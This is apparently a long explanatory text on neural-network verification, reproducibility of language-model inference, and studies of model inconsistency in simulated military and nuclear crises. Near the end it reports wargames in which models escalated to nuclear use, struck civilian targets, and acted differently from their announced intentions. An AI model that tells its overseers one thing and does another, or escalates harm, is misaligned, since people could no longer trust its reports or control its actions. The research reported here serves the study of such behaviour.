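A network is hard to verify because each of its 300 internal units either passes its sum on or, if the sum is negative, outputs zero. This gives up to $2^{300}$ combinations, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Within any one combination, the network is a linear function and easy to check. Reluplex avoids most of the combinations by considering a unit's two cases separately only when necessary, but no known method avoids them in every case.

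Katz and colleagues proved that 42 networks never advise "clear of conflict" in specified situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. They also proved for 41 networks that this advice always scores well when the other aircraft is distant and much slower, but ran out of time on four others, after about four and a half days of computing. They could not determine whether one network might advise a strong turn despite a large vertical separation. They also found a real discrepancy between another network and the lookup table, which the developers planned to fix by retraining the network.

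One property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advice for a distant, slow aircraft, and 35 networks violated it. The networks had a strong tendency to repeat their previous advice. The researchers reconsidered the requirement and decided that this behaviour was acceptable. A proof can show that a network satisfies a property, but people still have to judge whether the property is the right one to require.

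The proofs also show how a deterministic network can surprise its users. At one of five points that Katz and colleagues tested, changing each input by up to 0.025 (in the network's own units) could never alter the advice, but changes of up to 0.05 could. They could locate this boundary around single points, but proved a similar property for all inputs at once only on small networks. They did not prove that an aircraft which follows the advice will avoid a collision. That depends on a sequence of decisions and on how both aircraft move, which a run-time monitor calculates.

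Nine years later, ACAS Xu is still a test problem for such programs. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list networks with anywhere from a few hundred to 138 million parameters, while ACAS Xu has 13,000. But the programs are asked only modest questions about the largest network, such as whether altering some pixels can change the label of one particular photograph. The competition's transformers, the type of network behind language models, are image classifiers with only two or three layers, because larger ones are too hard to verify. These small classifiers label about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

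Rounding causes problems even here, because many proofs assume exact arithmetic. Ladner and colleagues therefore check each claimed violation with one fixed version of the software on a specified type of processor. This makes the verdict repeatable, but they concede that a case very close to the boundary may still pass or fail depending on how a computer does the arithmetic. A careful engineer would want to repeat the check on the flight computer.

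### Limits that nobody can write as a formula

A monitor needs a quantity that sensors can measure, a threshold, a model of how the quantity will change and a safe backup. Altitude limits meet all four requirements, and some limits on weapons nearly do. For example, engineers could program a monitor to block a launch outside a permitted area or time window, using much the same mathematics as for forbidden airspace.

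The condition "this building is a lawful target" is different because it depends on what people are using the building for, who is inside, and how the expected harm to civilians compares with the military advantage. No sensor measures these things directly. Developers could train a second network to estimate them, but that monitor would itself be an unverified network. Legal reviewers can consider in advance how such a network performs, but they cannot establish who will be in a particular building on a particular day.

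Engineers can replace the judgment with something measurable, such as the distance to the nearest site on a no-strike list. A monitor could enforce that limit perfectly, but it would protect only the hospitals on the list. The Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were also a measurable substitute for judgment, and the Tornado met them.

Weapons may also lack a safe backup action. Pulling up is nearly always safe for an aircraft about to hit the ground. Holding fire would have saved the Tornado's crew, but at Dhahran a battery that did not fire left the barracks undefended. To choose the right default for such a weapon, engineers would first have to know whether the approaching object was hostile, which is the judgment the monitor was meant to check.

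## Why a language model's answer may not be repeatable, and what it costs to fix

No run-time monitor can check whether a written plan is sound, so an armed force that plans with a language model depends on testing the model beforehand and examining its outputs afterwards. Both are easier if the same prompt always produces the same output. Setting the temperature to zero stops the model from picking words at random, but the text can still change from run to run because computers round as they add, and adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total.

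### Addition that depends on order

AI models store their numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a limited number of significant digits along with a scale. The computer rounds after every addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the American AI company published in September 2025, gives an extreme example:

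$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0 \qquad\qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1$$

On the left, the computer adds 0.1 to a number so large that rounding removes the 0.1. On the right, the large numbers cancel first, so the 0.1 remains.

Rounding also causes smaller errors in ordinary sums, and the error can depend on how the numbers are grouped. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4, 4 and 4, which total exactly 1,012. Working from left to right, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000 after each addition, so the total stays at 1,000. If two processors share the work, one adds 1,000 and 4 and gets 1,000, while the other adds 4 and 4 and gets 8. Adding those results gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

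Language models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which do thousands of calculations at once. The small programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, add numbers in a fixed order as long as the size of the job stays the same. On a shared server the size varies, so the order can change, and the model's output can change with it. A common explanation is that the GPU's calculations finish in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines Lab found that this is not the main cause. When its researchers multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was identical to the last bit.

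### From server load to a different text

A server processes several users' requests together in a batch because a GPU works much more efficiently that way. In a large batch, each GPU core can compute whole sums on its own. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the kernel splits each sum among several cores and combines the partial totals, as in the example with two processors. The number of other people using the server therefore affects the order in which it adds the numbers for one officer's request.

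The new order shifts the logits slightly. When two tokens are nearly tied, this is enough to change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text changes as a result.

Thinking Machines Lab asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Both are correct, since Queens is part of New York City.

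In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time on a small model, then again on a busy server. The two texts produced for each request typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference. After it, most pairs had almost no further run of matching tokens.

The effect can change the final answer too. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) changed only the batch size, the number of GPUs and the type of GPU, and one reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition varied by up to 9%.

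In principle, an investigator could repeat an old answer by recreating the whole batch. That would require a record of every user's requests and when each one arrived, which is hardly practical.

### Adding in the same order every time

Thinking Machines Lab removed the variation by rewriting the kernels to add in the same order whatever the batch size, a property called batch invariance. For matrix multiplication, the new kernel always divides the work the same way, even when another way would be faster. Attention, the step in which the model relates each token to earlier ones, is harder because the sums grow with the length of the text. An ordinary kernel might divide 1,000 entries into four blocks of 250 or five of 200, depending on whether four or five cores are free. The new one always divides them into three blocks of 256 and one of 232. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman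 were identical.

Making the answers repeatable slows the model down. On one GPU, a smaller model took 26 seconds to write 1,000 short answers with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version, and 42 seconds after the company improved the attention kernel. At 42 seconds, an armed force would need about 1.6 times as many GPUs to handle the same work. The company also reported a speed loss of about 20%, but only for matrix multiplication. It had made little effort to optimise any of this software.

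The developers of the two best-known open-source programs for running language models, vLLM and SGLang, soon added deterministic modes based on the same idea. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes SGLang's replacement kernels for normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention. When Gond and colleagues tested SGLang's deterministic mode on bulk work, it processed 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second than the ordinary mode.

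The slowdown grows when a server is near its limit, because requests start to queue. At 12 requests per second, SGLang's deterministic mode raised the median time for a complete answer from 2.15 to 4.64 seconds. At 18 per second, the median rose from 2.84 to 10.6 seconds, and the slowest 1% of requests took more than 71 seconds instead of 17. A headquarters would probably send most of its requests during a crisis, when delays would do the most harm.

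### Vosti: a definition and a proof

Other things vary on a server besides batch size. The server may read a long prompt in one piece or in several chunks, depending on how busy it is. It uses different code to read text and to write it. It also stores intermediate results for text it has already processed, so a second question about the same intelligence report may reuse results computed for the first.

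Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, define deterministic inference in a way that covers all of this. Take two runs of a server, $T_1$ and $T_2$, with the same configuration, and a request in each, $r_1$ and $r_2$. The requests have the same prompt and the same sampler state, which includes the random seed. Let $\text{view}_r(T)$ be the sequence of logits and tokens that the server produced for request $r$. The system is deterministic if, for every such pair,

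$$\text{view}_{r_1}(T_1) \preceq \text{view}_{r_2}(T_2) \quad \text{or} \quad \text{view}_{r_2}(T_2) \preceq \text{view}_{r_1}(T_1)$$

where $\preceq$ means "is identical to the beginning of". In other words, the two outputs must match bit for bit as far as the shorter one goes. Other users' requests, the chunks and the stored results do not appear in the condition, so they may vary but must not affect the output.

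The researchers then tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang against this definition, using one model from Meta and one from Google on a single GPU. Each mode can use either the FlashAttention 3 attention kernel or one written in the Triton language. The table gives the number of comparisons in which the logits matched exactly.

| Model | Software and attention kernel | Batch size (of 296) | Prompt chunks (of 90) | Reading or writing (of 384) | Stored results (of 14) |
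|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | vLLM, either kernel | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SGLang, FlashAttention 3 | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SGLang, Triton | 296 | 90 | 3 | 13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Vosti | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | vLLM, FlashAttention 3 | 193 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| Gemma 3 4B | vLLM, Triton | 242 | 0 | 192 | 13 |
| Gemma 3 4B | SGLang, FlashAttention 3 | 206 | 70 | 5 | 10 |
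| Gemma 3 4B | SGLang, Triton | 256 | 70 | 3 | 9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Vosti | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |

Three of the four deterministic set-ups passed in every category on Llama, but all four failed in every category on Gemma, including batch size, the problem they were built to solve. The test is strict, because a pair counts as a mismatch if the score of any token in the vocabulary differs by even one bit, which may be too little to change the text. Qin and colleagues therefore describe the mismatches as limits of scope and not necessarily as bugs. Still, a buyer who saw only the Llama results would be misled about how these set-ups perform on Gemma.

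One cause of the Gemma failures involves layers in which each token draws only on a limited stretch of the preceding text. Some of Gemma's layers work this way. FlashAttention 3 uses a length limit for the whole batch to determine whether it needs to enforce that restriction, so one user's long document can change which code runs for another user's short question.

The researchers built their own server software, Vosti, so that they could prove it deterministic. The first part of the proof covers the engine, which schedules requests and manages stored results. It shows that every stored result is identical to the one the model would compute from scratch for the same text. This is true when the server starts, because it has stored nothing yet, and every later step keeps it true, whether the engine shares, deletes or recomputes stored results. The logits for a request therefore depend only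 on the text so far.

That argument assumes that each kernel gives a request the same result regardless of what else is in the batch. The second part of the proof establishes this. An analysis program compares two runs of one kernel, for example one with a request alone and one with the same request in the middle of a batch. It checks that the request's numbers go through the same operations in the same order both times. This is possible because Vosti's kernels divide their work according to the model's fixed dimensions, not the batch size.

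A computer checks the engine proof in under a minute, but the proof is about 65,000 lines long for 14,000 lines of working code. It also assumes that some things work correctly, including the compiler that turns the kernels into GPU instructions. To check these assumptions, the researchers made 784 comparisons on each of seven Llama and Gemma models, and all 5,488 matched.

Vosti generates text 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but more slowly than SGLang's deterministic modes and the ordinary modes of both programs. It also reads prompts more slowly than either program, which matters for staff who paste in long orders. It runs on only one GPU and does not support mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks. The Qwen model in the Feynman experiment is one of these.

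The proof does not establish whether the answers are right. Qin and colleagues point out that an engine that always produced the same meaningless token would satisfy their definition.

### Paying only for the requests that need it

With batch-invariant kernels, one request that needs determinism slows down the whole batch. Gond and colleagues measured SGLang at 931 tokens per second with 11 ordinary requests. When one of the 11 required a deterministic answer, total throughput fell to 415 tokens per second.

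The LLM-42 system relies on flips being rare. It generates tokens with the fast, ordinary kernels, then checks them in groups of, for example, 64. The check runs the same model over a fixed number of tokens, so the order of addition never changes. If the check produces the same tokens, the server releases them to the user. If the 40th token differs, for example, the server keeps the first 39, takes the checker's version of the 40th, discards the rest and continues from there. Each check yields at least one final token, so the process can't get stuck.

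In the mixed batch of 11, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second, about 2% fewer than with no deterministic requests. In bulk tests where every request needed determinism, it had to rewrite at most 11% of its tokens. However, the prototype briefly pauses all requests on the server during each check. It also cannot reuse stored results from one turn of a conversation to the next, which would slow down a long exchange with a planning assistant.

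A staff could use such a system to request repeatable answers for targeting and ordinary ones for drafting emails, but someone has to choose in advance. A summary that seemed routine in the morning may turn out to have misled a commander that afternoon, and the staff can't reliably reproduce it unless someone requested a repeatable answer at the time.

### Different chips, different answers

Neither Vosti nor LLM-42 ensures that different types of GPU produce the same output. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran three models on three generations of NVIDIA GPUs at temperature zero. At least two of the GPUs produced different text for between 31% and 100% of problems, depending on the model and the test.

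They also measured why tokens flip, which happens when the hardware changes the gap between the two highest logits by more than the gap itself. About 1% of tokens had a gap below 0.1, which means the first choice was at most about 10% more likely than the second. Below that level, the share of tokens at risk is proportional to the size of the numerical error. Arithmetic ten times more precise therefore gives about a tenth as many flips, but eliminating them requires exact agreement.

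If each token has a probability $p$ of flipping, the probability that an answer of $L$ tokens diverges somewhere is

$$1 - (1-p)^L$$

With the typical errors that the researchers measured, $p$ is roughly 0.3% for the usual 16-bit arithmetic and 0.0002% for 32-bit arithmetic.

| Length of answer | Chance of divergence, 16-bit | Chance of divergence, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens (a sentence or two) | 15% | 0.01% |
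| 500 tokens (about a page) | 79% | 0.09% |
| 5,000 tokens (a long plan) | nearly 100% | 0.9% |

These figures are approximate. The researchers' own, more careful calculation typically predicted about one and a half times the divergence they observed. The calculation still explains why a model may give the same one-line answer on two machines but never produce the same operations order on both.

An earlier method called LayerCast does the arithmetic in 32 bits, and in these tests it cut divergence to about half a percent or less. Cooper and colleagues went further by fixing the order of addition on every GPU. They also avoided tensor cores, the fast matrix units that differ between generations and whose internal rounding NVIDIA does not document. Their system, ReproFuse, ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast. No problem diverged in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test. One problem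 diverged in the twelfth because the researchers had not rewritten the attention kernel. Reproducibility on chips from other manufacturers is still unsolved.

A model can give different answers on the same GPU if the software changes. Chen (2026), in *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels*, tested models whose weights had been compressed to 8-bit whole numbers, a common way to fit a model onto a small machine. Two standard kernels ran the same compressed models on the same consumer GPU and produced different text for all eight prompts. Sums of whole numbers are exact, so the differences came from the last step, when the kernel multiplies the total by scale factors and rounds it.

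To fix this, Chen compressed the models again using only powers of two as scale factors. Multiplying a binary number by a power of two only moves the point, as multiplying by ten does in decimals, so it causes no rounding, unlike the Patriot's multiplication by 0.1. The two kernels then produced identical text for all eight prompts on models of three sizes, and a standard measure of prediction error changed by less than half a percent.

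The same work suggests that acceptance tests can miss rounding faults. Engineers often treat two kernels as equivalent if their results differ by no more than a small tolerance. When Chen deliberately introduced five kinds of rounding fault, a test suite using this criterion missed four of them in every trial, because the faults were no larger than the legitimate differences the tolerance had to allow.

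### Checking a record that nobody can repeat

Sometimes exact repetition is impossible, for instance because the original server no longer exists. An investigator who has the model's weights can still check whether a recorded output is plausible, using a method described in *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025).

The method uses the way in which much serving software draws tokens. The software adds a random number to each logit and picks the token with the highest total. If the random numbers follow what statisticians call a Gumbel distribution, and the software multiplies them by the temperature, this gives the same probabilities as the temperature formula. The seed determines the random numbers, so an investigator who knows it can recreate them. Suppose they are as follows for the model that has written "The brigade should", at temperature 1:

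| Next word | Logit | Random number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "defend" | 1.79 | −0.20 | 1.59 |
| "withdraw" | 1.10 | 0.50 | 1.60 |
| "attack" | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The investigator's computer produces "withdraw". If the record shows "defend", the gap between the two answers is 0.01, which rounding could easily explain. If it shows "attack", the gap is 1.50, which is too large for rounding to be a credible explanation, so either the configuration was different or somebody has altered the record.

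The investigator does this for every token, each time starting from the recorded text, so one mismatched token does not affect the rest of the comparison. In practice, more than 98% of tokens match exactly. The evidence comes from the average gap over many tokens. Karvonen and colleagues could tell almost perfectly within 300 tokens whether a provider had secretly compressed the model to 4 bits, but detecting subtler changes took thousands.

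DiFR is therefore better suited to auditing a service than to settling a dispute about one short message. A 50-token recommendation might be enough to reveal a crude forgery, but it would be too short to reveal a slight misconfiguration. A second version of the method needs as few as two tokens, but only if the server saved a compressed fingerprint of the model's internal calculations when it generated them. Both versions check only whether the stated model produced the output, so a bad recommendation from the right model would pass.

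### The case against deterministic inference

In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue that making language models deterministic is a mistake. A model assigns different probabilities to a range of possible answers, and a single fixed answer hides that range. Testers who see one answer per prompt will overlook rare but dangerous ones. They may also think a model is reliable when a slight rewording of the prompt would make it fail. Determinism can also help an attacker, because a prompt that defeats the model's safeguards once will do so every time.

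Suppose a model recommends the wrong building in 3% of runs at its normal temperature. A single run at temperature zero will give either the right building or the wrong one, but it won't reveal the 3% error rate. Testers who draw 100 answers at the normal temperature have about a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once.

But this is an argument against temperature zero, not against deterministic computation. With a seeded sampler, such as the one in SGLang that Gond and colleagues adopted, testers can resample by running the prompt with 100 different seeds, and replay any answer by reusing its seed. If seed 57 produced the wrong building, an engineer can reproduce that failure as often as necessary. The definition in *Vosti* allows for this, because the sampler state is one of the things it holds fixed. Varying the seeds in service would also deny an attacker some of the certainty that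 Joshi and colleagues worry about.

Accidental variation is also a poor way to learn how uncertain a model is. Rounding could change the answer between "Queens" and "New York City" only if the two continuations were nearly tied, so random draws at temperature 1 would have picked each about equally often. The busy server instead produced "Queens" 992 times and "New York City" 8 times, a ratio that depended on which batch sizes happened to occur during the test. Joshi and colleagues themselves want variation to reflect the model's real uncertainty and not uncontrolled numerical noise, which is a reason to remove the noise.

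### What a fixed configuration leaves open

An armed force that does all of this still faces prompt sensitivity and repeatable errors. To replay an agent's work, it also needs a record of any live data the agent received. Some changing inputs are easy to miss. Cooper and colleagues found that the template for one of their models inserted the day's date into every prompt. When a series of tests ran past midnight, up to 38% of problems seemed to diverge between GPUs, although the difference came from the date and not the hardware.

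How much of this a force can control depends on where the model runs. On a classified network with its own servers, it can freeze the weights, drivers and serving software and choose deterministic kernels. Isolating the network from the internet does not by itself make outputs repeatable, because the servers still batch different users' requests together. Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, cites the view of the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre sponsored by the US Department of Defense, that people often overstate the nondeterminism of machine learning and that careful engineering can control it. The work on batch-invariant kernels largely supports this view for one type of machine. But when a force replaces its GPUs, it may be able to repeat old answers only on a machine it has kept for the purpose.

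When a vendor hosts the model, the customer controls little more than the prompt and a few settings. The vendor can change or withdraw the model, as Hatta notes. OpenAI lets customers set a seed and returns a code that helps them notice changes in its systems, but it promises only "mostly consistent" results, according to Joshi and colleagues. A bug that kept Anthropic's software from choosing the most likely tokens went undetected for weeks, according to Karvonen and colleagues. Customers cannot run DiFR on a model whose weights are secret, so they would need a contract requiring the vendor to run it or to keep old versions available.

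A laptop in a command vehicle that serves one officer at a time always has a batch of one, which removes the main source of variation. But it probably runs a compressed model on a different chip from the servers at headquarters. An investigator who replays the officer's prompt on those servers may get a different plan, and could wrongly conclude that the officer had changed the record. It is safer to replay the prompt on the same laptop or, if that did not survive, on an identical one with the same software.

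## Crisis simulations: how much a model's advice changes between runs

Replaying a prompt on the right laptop recovers one answer, but it does not show how different the advice might have been with another random seed or if another officer had asked. To measure this, researchers give a model the same invented crisis many times and compare its answers. They usually take the crisis from a wargame, an exercise in which players act as leaders or commanders in a simulated conflict.

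*Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth, 2024) was the first study to measure how much models' free-form advice changes between runs. In its scenario, the United States and China confront each other in the Taiwan Strait, and the model recommends a course of action to the American president. The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and four OpenAI models. At temperature 1, each model answered the same prompt 20 times, which gives 190 pairs of answers to compare, and the researchers repeated this 20 times per model.

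### Scoring the difference between two answers

Counting shared words would be a poor way to compare advice. "People like foreign cars" and "consumers prefer imported cars" have one word in common but mean nearly the same. The researchers instead used BERTScore, in which a separate language model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects the token's meaning in its context. Two vectors have a cosine similarity of 1 if they point in the same direction. The method pairs each token with its closest counterpart in the other answer. If one answer has $n$ tokens with vectors $x_i$ and the other has $m$ tokens with vectors $y_j$, then

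$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \max_j \cos(x_i, y_j) \qquad P = \frac{1}{m}\sum_j \max_i \cos(x_i, y_j) \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The researchers rescaled $F$ to run from about 0 to 1 and subtracted it from 1, so that a higher number means less agreement. The inconsistency score for a set of 20 answers is the average over its 190 pairs. To interpret the scores, the researchers altered answers to general-knowledge questions in known ways.

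| Texts compared | Inconsistency score |
|---|---|
| Identical texts | 0 |
| Some words replaced by synonyms | 0.08 (average) |
| Words or sentences reordered | 0.17 (average) |
| Meaning changed, wording kept as close as possible | 0.37 (average) |
| "I like apples" and "she dislikes driving" | 1 |

The researchers treated an inconsistency score of 0.25 or more as a sign of at least some difference in meaning. In the Taiwan Strait scenario, all five models scored far above the levels for text changed only by synonyms or reordering. GPT-4 was the least consistent, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini were the most consistent.

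One pair of answers from GPT-4 scored 0.73, as high as the average for the most inconsistent set. Both answers recommend diplomacy, but they differ on what the fleet should do. The first recommends talks through the United Nations, withdrawing a damaged destroyer for repairs and sending no more troops for now. The second recommends a closed session of the UN Security Council and a hotline to the other side. It also recommends spending $200 million to speed up automated defences for the fleet and letting crews use flares and sound cannon against Chinese militia boats.

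The example also shows a weakness of the score. Texts whose meaning had changed completely averaged only 0.37, because their wording stayed close to the original. By this measure, "withdraw the destroyer" and "reinforce the destroyer" could look more alike than two compatible plans by different writers. The score is good evidence that the answers differed, but a commander would still have to read them to know whether the differences mattered. The researchers also read samples and found courses of action with few or no similarities.

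All five models gave more consistent advice in a second experiment, where the question was narrower than in the opening scenario. This time, an American ship misfires and causes Chinese casualties, and China then either calls for calm or demands more control over the disputed territory. The researchers suggest that a specific incident leaves fewer reasonable responses to choose from. If so, military staff should get more consistent advice when they ask how to answer one Chinese statement than when they ask what to do about Taiwan.

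### Rewording compared with random sampling

Lowering the temperature made the advice more consistent, but at 0.2 the answers still differed more than texts with the same meaning should. The researchers then set the temperature to zero and varied the prompt. They reworded each bullet point in the briefing in two ways without changing its meaning, then assembled 20 versions by choosing at random between the original and the two rewordings of each point. They left Claude out of this test because its developer did not guarantee repeatable output at temperature zero.

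Shrivastava and colleagues found that pure rewording of this kind caused about as much inconsistency as sampling at a temperature of 0.2 for three of the four models, and less for GPT-4. For all four, it caused much less than sampling at temperature 1. In their abstract, they make a stronger claim than these results support, that rewording can change the advice more than random sampling does.

Larger changes to the prompt had larger effects. The researchers made another 20 prompts by combining five international crises, two roles for the model and two countries for it to advise. For most models, the resulting inconsistency was similar to that from sampling at temperatures of 0.6 to 0.8. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, it exceeded the inconsistency at temperature 1. The researchers assumed that all these prompts called for the same decision, but acknowledged that what a model has learned about each conflict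 might affect its answer. A human adviser might also have good reason to treat two crises differently.

Even the weaker result matters to a headquarters, because two officers will rarely describe a crisis in the same words. At temperature zero, each officer might get exactly the same answer every time they repeat their own prompt, but the two officers' answers could still differ in meaning.

Translation is a more drastic form of rewording. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) asked models to reason in Japanese, and some recommended a nuclear strike far less often than they did in English. American and Japanese staffs could therefore get different advice from the same model about the same crisis.

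### From single answers to whole games

In a longer simulation, each decision changes the situation the model faces next. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had one model play eight nations at once for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. They ran each combination of model and scenario ten times. In some runs with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, a score for the severity of the nations' actions rose by more than half in a single turn, with no predictable pattern.

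The most extreme actions were rare. In a scenario with no initial conflict, nuclear attacks made up 0.21% of GPT-3.5's actions, or about 1.2 per run. That average does not show how much the number of attacks varied between runs. Twelve attacks in ten runs could mean one or two in each run, or twelve in one run and none in the others.

Drinkall reported the average number of strikes on civilian targets, such as hospitals and refugee camps, and the share of runs that had any. Each model played six nations for 14 turns in each of 30 runs. The last column below divides the average by the share, which gives the average number of strikes in runs that had at least one.

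| Model | Runs with any civilian strike | Average civilian strikes per run | Average in runs that had any |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | about 2 in 3 | 3.47 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4o | about 1 in 3 | 1.50 | 4.5 |
| Gemini-2.5 | about 1 in 6 | 0.90 | 5.4 |

Gemini-2.5 averaged about a quarter as many strikes on civilian targets per run as LLaMA-3.1 because it attacked such targets in fewer runs. In the runs where it did, it ordered about as many strikes as the other models. Someone who watched a single game would probably have seen no such strikes and concluded that Gemini-2.5 respected the distinction between soldiers and civilians. Drinkall set ten of the 30 runs in each of three regions, so they were not exact repeats, but the region made little difference to these figures.

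### Payne's nuclear tournament

In the best-known of these simulations, from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games. Each model played six games against each rival and one against itself. On every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Neither saw the other's choice until both had moved.

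The players chose from a 30-step escalation ladder, adapted from one that the American strategist Herman Kahn devised in the 1960s. They saw descriptions of the steps but not the values Payne gave them for analysis. Complete surrender is −95 and a return to the starting positions is 0. All-out conventional war is 100, a public statement that nuclear weapons are under consideration is 125, a limited nuclear strike on a military target is 450, and a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities is 1,000.

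| Model | Actions close to the announced one | Games at 450 or above | Games at 850 or above | Games at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The models differed in how much their behaviour varied as well as in how aggressive they were. Claude's highest step in a game was typically 850, a threat to destroy cities, whether or not the scenario had a deadline. Gemini's highest step varied widely. Payne gives its interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the results) as 338 in one place and 244 in another, and either figure covers several steps of the ladder.

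GPT-5.2's actions matched its announcements most closely, but its behaviour depended heavily on whether the game had a deadline. In games without one, its median highest step was 175, and it lost all four games against other models. In games that ended on a fixed turn, its median was 900, and it won six out of eight. Gemini twice cited GPT-5.2's record of restraint shortly before GPT-5.2 destroyed it. A tester who had watched only the games without a deadline would also have expected restraint. Military planning often involves deadlines, so a test that omits them could miss the behaviour that matters most.

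These differences do not measure how much a model's play changes between runs, because Payne did not systematically repeat the same match in the same scenario. The scenario, opponent and deadline varied together, along with chance. Payne cautions that 21 games are too few for robust statistics, and that the effects of the deadlines cannot be fully separated from those of other scenario details.

The simulation also added its own randomness. When a player chose a step at 125 or above, there was a 5%, 10% or 15% chance that an "accident" would raise the action by one to three steps. The opponent saw only the result. Full-scale nuclear war, the top step at 1,000, occurred three times in the tournament. Two of these were accidents, after GPT-5.2 had chosen 950 (one step below) in one case and 725 (three steps below) in the other. In the third, Gemini chose 1,000 deliberately.

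Payne could tell these cases apart because the simulation recorded the action each player chose as well as the action that took effect. An investigator who saw only the outcomes would have concluded that GPT-5.2 twice decided to destroy a country. A real command system can also change an order between the model's output and its execution, so its records need to include both the model's output and the action carried out.

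### What the 95% refers to

King's College London announced the results in *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026). The headline refers to threats, but further down the page Payne says that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of games. The paper contains both figures, and each evidently means 20 of 21 games.

At least one player made a nuclear threat or similar signal in every game, and in 95% of games both did. At least one player reached 450, the value for limited nuclear use, in 95% of games. The exception was a game that GPT-5.2 played against itself, in which neither side went above 125 in 40 turns. The rates for individual models are lower, between 64% and 86%, because the 95% figure counts a game if either player reached 450.

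The figure for nuclear use may still be slightly too high, because two of the steps above 450 are threats. Step 850 is an ultimatum aimed at major cities, and step 950 is a final warning. A game in which a player threatened cities but nobody used a nuclear weapon would therefore count as nuclear use. Payne mentions three occasions when a player made such a threat without that commitment, though somebody may have used a weapon later in those games.

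The rules also encouraged escalation. On each turn, the player who chose the higher step generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. In one scenario, players were told that whoever struck first would probably survive, and that failing to do so meant "certain destruction". No model ever chose any of the eight steps that involved a concession, which Payne calls "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming". This is less puzzling given that conceding usually meant losing territory. The tournament shows that these models will use nuclear weapons in a game that rewards it, but the 95% figure is not an estimate of how often they would recommend nuclear use to a real government.

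### Asking the same nuclear question five times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), released in August 2026, measures run-to-run variation directly. The researchers work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, and at Scale AI, one of the Thunderforge contractors. They wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear crises, arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons, then turned them into 9,514 prompts by changing the country that the model advises and adding sentences that raise the stakes. They ran every prompt five times on each of eight models at temperature 1 and collected about 380,000 answers.

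In the crisis scenarios, a model chooses between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. The table shows how often its five answers to a crisis prompt were all the same, and how often they included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. The last column gives Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement observed between runs, $D_o$, with the disagreement expected by chance, $D_e$:

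$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| Model | All five answers the same | Both nuclear and non-nuclear answers | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 72% | 13% | 0.78 |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% | 0.66 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-235B | 37% | 27% | 0.65 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% | 0.62 |
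| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% | 0.46 |
| All models | 43% | 24% | |

Giving the same answer five times is a demanding standard. A model that gave its most common answer 84.5% of the time would meet it on only 43% of prompts. But two officers who each asked such a model once would still get different answers more than a quarter of the time. On nearly one prompt in four, the answers differed on whether to threaten or use nuclear weapons at all.

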